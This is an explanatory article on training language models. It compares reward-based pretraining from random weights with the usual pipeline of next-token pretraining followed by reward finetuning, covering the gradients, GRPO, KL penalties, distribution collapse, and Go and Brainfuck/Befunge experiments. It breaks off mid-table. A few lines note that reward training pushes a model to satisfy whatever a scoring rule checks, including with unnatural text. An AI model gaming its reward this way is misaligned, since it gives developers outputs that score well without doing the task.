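# Reward-based pretraining compared with supervised pretraining followed by reward-based finetuning in language models

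## What are the two ways of training a language model?

A language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time. Developers usually train one in two phases. They first fit the model to an enormous body of text written by people. They then apply reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which the model generates answers, each answer receives a score, and the training program changes the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Reward-based pretraining uses reinforcement learning in place of the text-fitting phase. Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *General Reasoning Requires Learning to Reason from the Get-go*, hypothesizing that a model that begins by imitating text may end up with a limited way of reasoning that later rewards cannot easily change.

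### Tokens, probabilities and weights

The small pieces of text are called tokens, and they can be whole words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks. Vocabulary size varies between models; Han and colleagues assume about 40,000 tokens for natural language. Given any sequence of tokens, the model outputs the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. To generate text, the program draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the end of the sequence and repeats the process. The next-token probabilities therefore also determine a probability distribution over whole texts. Reinforcement learning researchers call the model, viewed this way, a policy.

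The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers inside its neural network, and training adjusts them. Both ways of training start with random weights, and at that point the model spreads its probability roughly evenly over the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 40,000 tokens, the chance that an untrained model produces one particular ten-token answer is about 1 in 10^46.

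### The standard pipeline

*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual order as pretraining, then supervised finetuning, then reinforcement learning. The prompt "A box holds 12 eggs. How many eggs do 7 boxes hold?" can show what each stage changes.

Supervised pretraining (SPT) comes first. Developers gather books, articles and web pages, and the training program goes through them token by token. At each position, it adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability the model gives to the token that actually came next. Nobody has to label the data, because each token serves as the label for the tokens before it, so the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) classes the method as self-supervised. Han and colleagues call it "supervised", which fits in one respect, since each position has a single correct answer, the token that appears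 in the text.

Han and colleagues call such a corpus passive data. People produced it before the model existed, and it mostly records the results of their thinking without the steps. For example, a page of school exercises may well have "84" in the answer key without showing how to get it.

This stage produces a base model. Given the egg prompt, it might continue with "84". It might just as easily continue with a second exercise about apples, because worksheets list one question after another and it was trained only to produce plausible continuations.

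Supervised finetuning (SFT) keeps the same objective but changes the text. Developers use a much smaller set of prompts with good answers, written by people or by a stronger model, and train the base model to predict those answers. One example might pair a question about boxes of pencils with a short, correct reply. After training on enough examples, the model reliably treats the egg prompt as a question and replies in the same form as the examples.

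In the last stage, reward-based finetuning (RFT), developers stop giving the model text to imitate. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) lists three components of RFT, which are a base model, a reward function and a set of prompts. The model generates several complete outputs, called rollouts, for the egg prompt, say eight. The reward function then scores each rollout. A verifiable reward is a score computed by a fixed rule, for instance 1 if the last number in the output is 84 and 0 otherwise. Developers can also score rollouts with a second model trained on human preferences, which is common when no rule can determine whether an answer is good. If three of the eight rollouts end in 84, the training program makes those three more likely and the other five less likely. The updated model then generates new rollouts for the next round.

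A rollout can include a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model generates before its answer, as in "Seven tens are 70, seven twos are 14, so 84." The rule in the example checks only the final number, so training makes 84 more frequent along with any steps that tend to lead to it, whether or not a person would have solved the problem that way.

To measure the effect of this stage, researchers often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. A model that solves the egg problem in one attempt out of ten has a pass@1 of 10% on it and, if the attempts are independent, a pass@16 of about 81%. A test-wide pass@1 of 10% can also come from a model that always solves one problem in ten and never solves the other nine, but that model's score stays at 10% however many attempts it gets. Much of the dispute over what the reward stage adds is about the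 gap between pass@1 and pass@k at higher values of k. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), a study of chess-playing models, found that reinforcement learning can raise pass@1 without consistently raising pass@16.

*ZeroHero* (Sorokin, Volovikova et al., 2026) applies the pipeline on a very small scale. It trains language agents of at most about 50 million parameters for single tasks, among them Crafter, a survival game with 22 achievements that the agent plays through text descriptions. A far larger model played first, and the small agents learned to predict its responses. With the largest set of expert games, this imitation brought them to between 8.6 and 8.7 achievements per episode. An agent with 5 million parameters, which had seen only about a quarter as many expert decisions, then played for reward and averaged 14.3 achievements, against a reference of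 12 for the expert. Those last figures come from play during training, not from a held-out test. The paper describes its agents as trained "from scratch" in its title, and their weights did start out random, but they were trained with reward only after they had learned from text.

### Reward-based pretraining

Han and colleagues define reward-based pretraining (RPT) as pretraining with a reward objective. The model generates a sequence and receives rewards that may depend on part or all of the output, and training adjusts the model's weights to increase the expected total reward. The data comes from the model's own interactions from the first step. Further training on the same kind of objective after pretraining is reward-based finetuning.

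| Stage | Weights at the start | Data | What training raises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised pretraining (SPT) | Random | Fixed text | Probability of the next token in the text |
| Supervised finetuning (SFT) | Pretrained | Fixed example answers | Probability of the next token in the answers |
| Reward-based finetuning (RFT) | Pretrained | The model's own rollouts | Expected reward |
| Reward-based pretraining (RPT) | Random | The model's own rollouts | Expected reward |

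As the table shows, RPT and RFT differ only in their starting weights. RPT and SPT start from the same weights but differ in data and objective.

The first of these is where the data comes from. According to a blog post accompanying *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (Bansal and colleagues, 2026), next-token training approximates a static, external dataset, while reinforcement learning works on the model's own generations. These approaches are usually called off-policy and on-policy, respectively. A corpus stays the same however good the model is, but rollouts change with the model, which is why *Agentic Large Language Models* describes reinforcement learning as inherently circular. A capable model generates useful material to learn from, while a model with random weights generates noise, and practically all of its rollouts on the egg prompt would get no reward.

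The two methods also have different objectives. Suppose the corpus contains a question about how many eggs seven boxes of twelve hold, followed by "Seven boxes hold 84 eggs." Training for likelihood makes the model more likely to produce that sentence after the question, and would do the same for a misprint that read "74". If the scoring rule checks only the final number, training for reward treats every output that ends in 84 alike, whether it is "12 × 7 = 84", a page of careful working, or a muddled argument. Likelihood therefore trains the model to imitate what people wrote, including their mistakes, while reward trains it to satisfy whatever the scoring rule can check.

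Han and colleagues use multiplication to illustrate what they hope to gain from reinforcement learning. Passive data would consist of lines such as "3 × 4 = 12". They would prefer lines that spell out the procedure, such as "3 × 4 = 4 + (4 + 4) = 12", but people have written down far too few of these, so they propose generating them with reinforcement learning.

They call reinforcement learning from scratch in natural language "infeasible" because a random search through 40,000 tokens would almost never find a rewarded answer. Their plan starts with synthetic tasks and games that use only a few tokens, where a random model sometimes succeeds. The vocabulary and difficulty then increase gradually, and the resulting network is finally transferred to language, perhaps by keeping its middle layers and replacing the layers that read and produce tokens. They leave open which tasks to use and how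 the transfer would work.

### Where the terms come from, and two clashes of names

Seungwook Han, Jyothish Pari and Pulkit Agrawal of MIT and Samuel Gershman of Harvard posted their paper as a preprint on 26 February 2025, then posted a revised version on 5 June under a new title, *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*. It appeared in July in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) as a position paper, a category for papers that argue for a view. The paper includes experiments to support its argument, but its central claim about language models remains a hypothesis.

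Within months, the abbreviation RPT had a second meaning. Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) used the name Reinforcement Pre-Training for a method in which a model reasons before predicting the next token of an existing text and receives a reward if the prediction is right. They started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model that had already been pretrained and further trained in reasoning. By the definitions above, their method is reward-based finetuning on an unusual task. Later work, such as *LoopRPT* (2026), also uses the label. The similarly named *RLP* introduces reward in the last phase of pretraining, again after a great deal of next-token prediction. It is safest to use RPT only for Han and colleagues' proposal and to write out the name of Dong and colleagues' method.

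The abbreviation RFT also has more than one meaning. Some papers use it for rejection-sampling finetuning, in which developers sample many answers, keep the correct ones and train the model on them by next-token prediction. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) compares a method it calls RFT with GRPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, on the same prompts. The two methods differ in how they use the sampled outputs. A reader who took RFT to mean reward-based finetuning there would misunderstand the comparison.

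### Has anyone compared the two recipes directly?

As of October 2026, no published study seems to have trained a general language model from random weights by reward alone and compared it with a model of equal size from the standard pipeline. Han and colleagues compared the two approaches in Go on a small board. For language, they used Qwen 1.5B, which was already pretrained, and tested whether supervised finetuning before the reward stage hurt the model. They describe this test as a proxy, not a full comparison of supervised and reward-based pretraining.

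Several later projects address part of the question. Bansal and colleagues trained a model from scratch and applied reinforcement learning to unfinished checkpoints, so some next-token training always came first. Han and Agrawal, with Dan Lee and Akarsh Kumar, used synthetic data before language in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026), but the model learns the synthetic data by next-token prediction too. The open-source project avataRL trains a GPT-2-type network purely by reinforcement learning, according to its page on SourcePulse, a software directory. However, the scores come from a referee model that learned from real text, so the text still determines what earns a reward. The directory's summary is weak evidence for anything more.

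Investors have also funded the general idea. David Silver, who helped create DeepMind's Go programs, founded Ineffable Intelligence to build systems that learn by trial and error instead of mainly from internet text, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence*. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, gives the company's valuation as $5 billion. This funding is only weak evidence that the approach will work for language.

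The closest attempt in 2026 came from Meta, where Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) reset a 1.4-billion-parameter model to random weights and trained it for 21,000 steps on stretches of 128 tokens (*Self-Improving Training & Thinking*). In their most successful variant, the model generated one continuation of a web document, a stronger model rewrote the document's original continuation, and a judge model chose between the two. Training then made the model more likely to produce the chosen continuation. The judge usually chose the rewritten text early on, but chose the model's own continuations more often as the model improved.

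On ordinary documents, a separate judge preferred the finished model's continuations to those of an existing Llama 2 model of the same size in 32.4% of cases. In the same comparison, a model trained for the same number of steps on plain next-token prediction was preferred in 1.3% of cases. Reward alone did not produce this large gap. The judge was trained through the standard pipeline, and much of the text the finished model learned from, especially at the start, was another model's rewrite of human writing.

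## What does each objective push the model towards?

Supervised pretraining and reward-based training change the model's weights by nearly the same rule, but they differ in how much influence each text has. This difference is why supervised pretraining preserves the variety of its data, while reward-based training tends to reduce it.

### The two objectives

Call the corpus D, and let x be one text in it, consisting of the tokens x₁, x₂, …, xₙ. In the notation of Han and colleagues, slightly simplified, supervised pretraining maximises

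L(θ) = Σ (over texts x in D) Σ (over t = 1 to n) log π(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here θ is the model's weights, and π(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) is the probability the model assigns to token t given the tokens before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives π(x), the probability of the whole text, so the inner sum equals log π(x). The natural logarithm is 0 for a probability of 1, −0.69 for 0.5, −4.6 for 0.01 and −9.2 for 0.0001. It falls without limit as the probability approaches 0, so L drops sharply when the model assigns almost no probability to a token in the corpus.

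Reward-based training, whether it comes first or after pretraining, maximises

J(θ) = E (over x sampled from π) [r₁(x) + … + rₙ(x)]

The symbol E means an average, here over texts sampled from the model, and rₜ is the reward at step t. In the egg problem every reward before the end of the answer is zero, so r(x) can stand for the total. Since the model generates x with probability π(x), the same average is

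J(θ) = Σ (over all possible texts x) π(x) r(x)

### The two gradients

To improve either objective, the training program computes its gradient, written ∇, which lists how much the objective would change if each weight moved slightly. It then moves the weights a small step in that direction. The gradient of the likelihood objective is simple:

∇L = Σ (over texts x in D) ∇log π(x)

The gradient of J starts out as Σ r(x) ∇π(x), over all possible texts. Nobody can compute that sum, because there are far too many texts. However, the derivative of a logarithm gives ∇log π(x) = ∇π(x) / π(x), so π(x) ∇log π(x) can replace ∇π(x):

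∇J = Σ (over all possible texts x) π(x) r(x) ∇log π(x) = E (over x sampled from π) [r(x) ∇log π(x)]

This is an average over the model's own outputs, which the program can estimate from a few rollouts. *RL2ML* (2026) notes that REINFORCE and the other policy-gradient methods are based on this form.

Both gradients are weighted sums of ∇log π(x), the parameter change that makes text x more likely. ∇L weights each text by the number of times it occurs in the corpus, while ∇J weights it by its current probability under the model times its reward. An excellent solution that the model generates once in a billion attempts therefore contributes almost nothing to ∇J, but if it appears once in the corpus, it has a weight of 1 in ∇L.

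### Why likelihood training keeps the frequencies

Suppose a question occurs 100 times in the corpus, followed 70 times by answer A, 29 times by B and once by C. If the model gives these answers probabilities a, b and c, the 100 occurrences contribute 70 log a + 29 log b + log c to L. Moving a little probability from A to B lowers the first term by 70/a and raises the second by 29/b per unit moved, so L is at its maximum only when 70/a = 29/b = 1/c. Since the probabilities add up to 1, this gives a = 0.70, b = 0.29 and c = 0.01, the frequencies in the corpus.

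A model that gave A a probability of 0.98 and the others 0.01 each would have an average log-probability of −1.40 per occurrence, which is worse than the −0.65 of the model that matches the data, because it would make the 29 occurrences of B very improbable. This calculation doesn't depend on whether A is the correct answer.

*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) shows the same effect in small transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. The models were trained to multiply a list of numbers, each either +1 or −1. Some training examples gave all the intermediate products and the rest gave only the result. The models quickly learned to produce correct long answers, which included the intermediate products, but they could not learn to give the result in one step, so their short answers were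 no better than chance.

The models still generated long answers only as often as the data contained them. If a quarter of the training examples were long, a quarter of the sampled answers were long and correct. Half of the short answers were right by luck, which brought accuracy to 62.5%. Always taking the most likely next token lowered accuracy to about 50%, since the most likely answer was a short one. Tsilivis and colleagues attribute the matching frequencies to the next-token loss being "proper", meaning it is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. They prove the result for a simplified model made of linear predictors and observe it in transformers.

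### Why reward maximisation concentrates probability

If answers A, B and C have rewards of 0, 0.6 and 1, the reward objective is J = 0.6b + c, which doesn't depend on the corpus frequencies. Moving probability from A to B raises J, and so does moving it from B to C, so J is highest when C has all the probability.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this "distribution collapse". If one text has the highest reward, the optimal policy always generates that text. If several texts tie, any policy that generates only those texts is optimal, including one that repeats a single text. They argue that neither better exploration nor a perfect reward function would remove the problem, because J would still be highest for a policy that generates only the highest-scoring texts. As evidence that this happens in practice, they cite earlier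 studies in which reward training made outputs less fluent and less varied, in tasks from translation to writing code.

Training may reach the maximum of J slowly or not at all. In a model with one adjustable number per answer, converted into probabilities by a softmax, the gradient on each number is the answer's probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the current average. With starting probabilities of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01, the average reward is 0.184, and the gradient is −0.129 for A, +0.121 for B and +0.008 for C. Training therefore initially raises B's number about fifteen times as fast as C's, even though C has the higher reward.

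Sampling makes this worse. A group of eight rollouts has a 92% chance of not including C, and such a group provides no evidence that C is good. Early training therefore favours the best answer among those sampled reasonably often, which may not be the best answer available. If no rollout earns any reward, the estimated gradient is zero.

The multiplication task is a cleaner example of how reward can turn a rare behaviour into the usual one. Tsilivis and colleagues analysed STaR, an algorithm that repeats rejection-sampling finetuning over several rounds. If 25% of the model's initial samples are long and correct, and 37.5% are short and correct by luck, long answers make up 40% of what remains after STaR discards the mistakes. The model learns that proportion, and the next round raises it to 57%, with the odds of a long correct answer doubling each round.

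Long answers become the default once their share passes one third, so one round is enough in this idealised case. Starting from a share of 1%, it would take six rounds. Filtering by reward changed which texts the loss function was applied to, but not the function itself.

### How training uses these gradients in practice

Multiplying ∇log π(x) by the raw reward gives a noisy estimate of the gradient. If every rollout earns either 10 or 11, training pushes up the probability of every rollout it samples, and it takes many samples for the slightly larger push on the 11s to have a clear effect. Algorithms avoid this by subtracting a baseline from the reward, usually an estimate of the average reward for the prompt. The result is called the advantage. A fixed baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged because probabilities add up to 1, so they can't all rise together.

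An earlier algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) estimates the baseline with a second neural network. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, introduced GRPO (group relative policy optimization) as a cheaper alternative for its mathematics model. GRPO samples a group of G answers to the same prompt and uses the group itself as the baseline. As *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) sets it out, the advantage of answer i is

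Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R₁ … R_G) / (standard deviation of R₁ … R_G)

where Rᵢ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If three of eight rollouts solve the egg problem, the mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of +1.29 and each wrong one −0.77. If only one of eight is correct, its advantage is +2.65.

GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). In a correct solution to the egg problem, a pointless remark in the middle gets as much credit as the multiplication. The textbook also explains that developers accept this crude method because it saves memory. PPO has to keep the current policy, a reference policy and the value network in memory, while GRPO needs only the two policies. However, GRPO usually needs many more samples per prompt.

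Developers often make several updates from one batch of rollouts, so the model drifts away from the version that generated them. GRPO limits this drift using a method from PPO. For each token, it computes the ratio of the new probability to the old one. If the advantage is positive, the objective stops rewarding further increases once the ratio passes 1 + ε. If the advantage is negative, it stops rewarding further decreases once the ratio falls below 1 − ε. For example, with ε = 0.2 and a positive advantage, the objective stops rewarding increases to a token that started at probability 0.01 once it reaches about 0.012.

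Dividing by the standard deviation also changes how much a hard problem counts. Let p be the chance that one sampled answer is correct. Plain reward maximisation follows ∇p, while maximising log p follows ∇p / p, which is 100 times as large when p is 1%. GRPO falls in between. At the same success rate, dividing by the standard deviation multiplies ∇p by about 10, assuming a large group and ignoring the limit on the ratio.

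*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) connects the two objectives through a series:

∇log p = ∇pass@1 + ½ ∇pass@2 + ⅓ ∇pass@3 + …

Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term. The other terms reward the model for succeeding at least once in several attempts, and they matter most when success is rare. According to *RL2ML*, averaging ∇log π over only the successful rollouts estimates the full gradient, the direction that raises log p. With one success in eight rollouts, this means dividing by one, where ordinary reinforcement learning would divide by eight.

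Likelihood here has a narrower sense than in supervised pretraining, because only the correct answer is fixed in advance and the model still generates the reasoning that leads to it. Choosing between likelihood and reward therefore partly means choosing how strongly to weight rare successes, which developers can adjust without going back to imitating text.

### The KL penalty and its optimum

A common way to stop reward training from collapsing is to charge the model for moving away from a reference policy, normally the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The charge uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new policy π is from the reference π₀:

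KL(π, π₀) = E (over x sampled from π) [log (π(x) / π₀(x))]

It is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. Korbak and colleagues write the penalised objective as

J_KL = E (over x sampled from π) [r(x)] − β KL(π, π₀)

where β sets the price of moving. GRPO's original form adds the divergence directly to the loss instead of subtracting it from each reward, as *Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement-learning techniques for reasoning, explains.

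The best policy under this objective has an exact formula, and the proof takes only a few lines. Writing out both averages gives

J_KL = Σ π(x) [r(x) − β log π(x) + β log π₀(x)]

Now define a new distribution π\*, with Z chosen so that its probabilities add up to 1:

π\*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Taking logarithms of this definition gives r(x) + β log π₀(x) = β log π\*(x) + β log Z. Substituting that into the sum leaves

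J_KL = β log Z − β KL(π, π\*)

β log Z does not depend on π, and the divergence is zero when π = π\* and positive otherwise, so π\* is the optimum. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives essentially the same proof. π\* multiplies each text's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the text's reward, and β controls how steeply.

The table shows the formula's results for answers A, B and C, which have rewards of 0, 0.6 and 1. The reference model has learned the corpus frequencies.

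| Objective | A | B | C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of the corpus (the reference model) | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Reward with KL penalty, β = 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.38 |
| Reward with KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| Reward alone | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At β = 0.5, the factors are 1 for A, 3.3 for B and 7.4 for C. C gains the most in relative terms, but B started out 29 times as likely as C and ends up the most likely of the three. Putting all the probability on C would give a reward of 1 and a penalty of 2.3, which is worse than leaving the model unchanged. C overtakes B only when β falls below about 0.12.

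If the reference gave C a probability of exactly zero, C would stay at zero for every β, because the formula multiplies the reference probability by a factor. Language models almost never give a text a probability of exactly zero, so the formula can raise the probability of even very unlikely texts. In practice, sampling limits this, because the program cannot reinforce an answer that never appears among the rollouts.

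Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian inference, in which the reference model is the prior belief and the reward is the evidence. They conclude that the penalised objective works because it pulls the model towards a well-chosen target distribution, and that reward maximisation contributes little. They point out that supervised training also minimises a KL divergence, but from the data to the model. That divergence becomes very large if the model leaves out something in the data. The penalised objective uses the divergence from the model to π\*, which can stay fairly low even if the model leaves out some of the good answers, as long as it avoids the bad ones.

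Korbak and colleagues' argument is strongest for open-ended writing, where a model that produced only one story would be useless. It is weaker for arithmetic, where developers may be content with one reliable solution. Even there, they note that a varied distribution is useful for judging how certain the model is and for taking a majority vote over several answers.

The penalty would be much less useful in reward-based pretraining, because a reference model with random weights is close to uniform and has no knowledge of language to preserve. With a uniform reference over A, B and C and β = 0.5, C would have the highest probability, 0.63, because the reference would not favour A or B over it. But if only one of the roughly 10^46 possible ten-token answers received a reward of 1, β would have to fall below about 0.01 before the optimal policy gave that answer even odds. A pretrained reference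 makes nearly all nonsense very unlikely from the start, but it also favours whatever people wrote most often.

Han and colleagues object to the second effect. They acknowledge that developers use the penalty to stop models from earning reward with unnatural text, but argue that it also limits exploration. Their own Go experiments included such a penalty. Some recent recipes have dropped it. *AgentMath* (2025), which trains models to solve mathematics problems with software tools, omits the KL penalty from GRPO to encourage exploration. It also raises the upper limit on the probability ratio so that the probability of unlikely tokens can increase more with each batch. Without the penalty, π\* no longer describes where training is heading. Pretraining then influences the model through the starting weights and the answers the model can sample.

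### Next-token prediction as a kind of reward learning

The similarity between the two gradients raises the question of whether supervised pretraining is already reinforcement learning with an unusual reward. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity or Precision?*, show that in one sense it is. They treat each position in the corpus as a complete episode in which the model chooses one token. They then ask which reward would make the policy gradient equal to the ordinary next-token gradient. The answer is

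reward = 1 / π(token) if the token matches the text, and 0 otherwise

If the reward for picking the true token is 1/π, where π is the probability the model assigns to that token, the reward is 2 at a probability of 0.5 and 1,000 at 0.001. The model picks the true token with probability π, so the expected gradient is π × (1/π) × ∇log π, which simplifies to ∇log π, the same as in supervised pretraining.

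This factor preserves the corpus frequencies. If every correct guess earned a reward of 1, the model in the A, B and C example would maximise 0.70a + 0.29b + 0.01c by always answering A.

But the equivalence has limits. The derivation treats the reward as a constant while computing the gradient, even though the reward depends on the model. The average reward over the model's choices is always 1, however good or bad the model is, so there is no fixed score to maximise. The tokens before each choice also come from the corpus and not from the model's earlier choices, so a model trained this way never learns that an early step led to a good result fifty tokens later. Han and colleagues want reward to provide this kind of learning.

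Wu and colleagues used the formula to design variants of pretraining. One variant increased the reward for the true token, from 2 to about 2.3 at a probability of 0.5, which made the model's predictions more concentrated. Another reduced the reward to about 1.6 at the same probability and produced flatter predictions. They also changed the reward for wrong tokens, either penalising those outside the model's 100 most likely choices or giving a small bonus to those among the 100.

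The models were trained from scratch on 500 billion tokens of mostly general text, then on 100 billion with more reasoning material, and finally on mathematics problems using GRPO without a KL penalty. The 10-billion-parameter model uses only about 0.5 billion parameters for each token, and the 20-billion-parameter model uses about 1 billion. The table gives the models' average accuracy, in percent, on six mathematics benchmarks after 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, with 128 samples per problem.

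| Reward during pretraining | 4 billion parameters | 10 billion | 20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary next-token prediction | 20.5 | 14.4 | 34.8 |
| Larger reward for the true token | 21.3 | 16.2 | 36.1 |
| Smaller reward for the true token | 21.4 | 14.5 | 32.4 |
| Penalty for unlikely wrong tokens | 21.3 | 16.5 | 36.0 |
| Bonus for likely wrong tokens | 21.2 | 14.7 | 34.1 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that more concentrated predictions are a better starting point for reinforcement learning than flatter ones, even though flatter predictions give it more alternatives to try. They also report that the models with the flattest predictions lost their variety quickly once reinforcement learning began, and that their answers became much shorter.

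Results from the two larger models support that conclusion, but the gains over ordinary next-token prediction are only one to two points, with one reported run per setting. All four variants of the smallest model finished within 0.2 points of each other. The pass@64 results support the conclusion less. At 20 billion parameters, the model pretrained with the smaller reward had the lowest average accuracy of the five but the highest pass@64, at 68.0%, compared with 67.5% for the larger reward and 65.6% for ordinary pretraining.

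## Why might learning from text first hold a model back?

Han and colleagues argue that a model can predict passive data fairly well by learning surface patterns, and that reinforcement learning then starts from those patterns and stays close to them. Their evidence comes from two obscure programming languages and the board game Go, where a program that learned only by playing against itself overtook one that had first studied human games.

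### From missing steps to a poor starting point

The record of a Go game, like most passive data, lists the moves but not the reasons for them. A model might work out the reasons from enough examples, but Han and colleagues doubt that next-token prediction makes it do so, because learning easier patterns also reduces the prediction error.

A model trained on a text made up of sums, such as "5+3=8;2+1=3;4+7=11", can learn that an equals sign comes after a plus sign and a number without knowing how to add. In the six characters "5+3=8;", the format alone determines the plus sign, the equals sign and the semicolon. The 5 and the 3 are arbitrary, and only the 8 requires addition.

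Such a model would still have to guess every answer, which lowers the likelihood it assigns to the text, so the objective favours learning to add. But the model may still not learn the method in training. Tsilivis and colleagues' small transformers, for instance, learned to multiply only by writing out the intermediate products. This supports Han and colleagues' view that written-out steps matter, but it also shows that plain next-token prediction can teach those steps if the training text includes them.

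Their other example is an experiment by Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues (2024). Python numbers the items in a list from 0, while R and MATLAB number them from 1. When asked to write Python as if it counted from 1, many models kept counting from 0, the style they associated with Python, although they had presumably seen plenty of code in both styles. Han and colleagues take this as a sign that the models' reasoning depends on how people usually express a problem.

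The last step of the argument, according to Han and colleagues, is that pretraining may leave a model in a "local minimum" of reasoning ability when reinforcement learning begins, where small changes make it worse even though much better solutions exist further away. The phrase is loose, because a minimum of the next-token loss need not be a minimum for reward. A more precise worry is that a model that has learned human methods will mostly sample those, earn some reward with them and use them even more, while a better method that it almost never samples has little chance of being reinforced.

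But a model with random weights almost never tries the better method either. Han and colleagues acknowledge that pretraining both helps and limits exploration. Their hypothesis therefore holds only if good methods are easier to reach from random weights than from pretrained ones, at least on tasks simple enough for random attempts to sometimes succeed.

### A test in two obscure programming languages

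Han and colleagues used the programming languages Brainfuck and Befunge to test whether models can apply familiar algorithms in an unfamiliar setting. Both have few rules and can express any algorithm that Python can, but people have written very little code in them.

Brainfuck works on a row of memory cells, each holding a number. It has only eight commands, which move along the row, add or subtract 1, read or print a character, and mark the start and end of a loop. Computers store the letter K as the number 75. A Python program prints it with `print("K")`, while one way to do so in Brainfuck is

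`++++++++[>+++++++++<-]>+++.`

This puts 8 in the first cell, adds 9 to the second cell eight times, adds 3 to make 75, and prints the result. A Befunge program is a two-dimensional grid of symbols, and arrows in the grid set the direction of execution.

The test had three tasks each for Brainfuck and Befunge. One task in both languages was writing programs that print two-letter words. The other Brainfuck tasks were sorting five elements and copying five characters, and the other Befunge tasks were computing factorials and listing Fibonacci numbers. Every prompt contained the language's rules and some explained examples. The table gives accuracy in percent, and its results for the printing tasks are from prompts with ten example programs.

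| Model | Brainfuck: print | Sort | Copy | Befunge: print | Fibonacci | Factorial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 | 0 | 0 | 72 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10 | 0 | 0 | 93 | 2 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 74 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 32B | 2 | 0 | 9 | 94 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 13 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| o1 | 65 | 1 | 95 | 93 | 0 | 0 |

Han and colleagues report averages of about 12% in Brainfuck and 29% in Befunge. Most of the Brainfuck average comes from o1, an OpenAI model with extensive reinforcement learning for reasoning. Without o1, the average over all the reported conditions is about 3%. The Befunge average comes almost entirely from printing, where a model can change the letters in an example program. Going from one example to ten raised Qwen2.5 Coder 7B from 15% to 74%. No model scored above 2% on the two Befunge tasks that require a loop.

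These results show weak transfer. Models that can easily sort a list in Python could not do it in Brainfuck, even when given the language's rules. Some tasks had few problems, with 15 for factorial and one for Fibonacci, but sorting and copying had 100 each, and the Brainfuck printing task covered all 676 pairs of letters.

However, all six models learned from text first, so the test cannot show that a model trained by reward from the start would do better. The languages are awkward as well as rare. Writing the program for K requires splitting 75 into convenient factors and producing exactly the right number of plus signs, which is a different skill from knowing how to print a letter. Han and colleagues compare their prompts to the information a person would have when learning the language, but did not test any people.

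The best model, o1, is also a problem for their explanation. Improbable AI, the MIT laboratory behind the paper, presents o1's scores as a sign of "the value of learning to reason from scratch". But o1 did not learn from scratch, since OpenAI applied reinforcement learning after pretraining, as the paper itself says. If reinforcement learning is the reason o1 copied strings correctly 95% of the time when GPT-4o never did, then reward improved transfer in a model that had started with text. OpenAI has not published enough about the two models to rule out other causes. o1 also had no such advantage in Befunge, where with one example it printed words correctly 70% of the time, compared with 72% for GPT-4o.

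### How newer models handle unfamiliar languages

Models from early 2026 also did badly when they had to write such programs without much help. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) gave five models 80 short programming problems in Brainfuck, Befunge-98 and three other deliberately strange languages. The prompt included the language's documentation, and a program had to pass all six tests to count. The best models solved every problem in Python, but the highest score in the strange languages was 11.2%, which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached in Befunge-98 after up to five attempts with feedback from an interpreter, the program that runs the code. No model solved any problem above the easiest of the four levels in these languages.

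Adding three solved examples to the prompt improved accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points on average. Examples helped much more in Han and colleagues' Befunge printing task, probably because they were nearly the same as the test problems. Sharma and Chopra also cite Wang and colleagues (2025), who found that examples raised accuracy from 16.7% to 30.8% in Pyth, a language derived from Python.

Sharma and Chopra attribute the failures mainly to lack of training data. GitHub, the largest website for sharing code, has 684,596 repositories labelled as Python, 2,028 as Brainfuck, 125 as Whitespace and 86 as Befunge-98. But rarity alone does not explain the scores, and neither does weak reasoning. The models solved some problems in Befunge-98 and none in Whitespace, which has slightly more code online. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning, and the models often added visible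 characters, which the interpreter rejects.

The scores were very different when the models could work as a programmer would. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) gave agents the same 80 problems in four of the languages. The agents could edit files, run code any number of times and submit up to three answers per problem. The table shows the percentage of problems GPT-5.4 solved at its highest reasoning setting.

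| Conditions | Brainfuck | Befunge-98 | Whitespace | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
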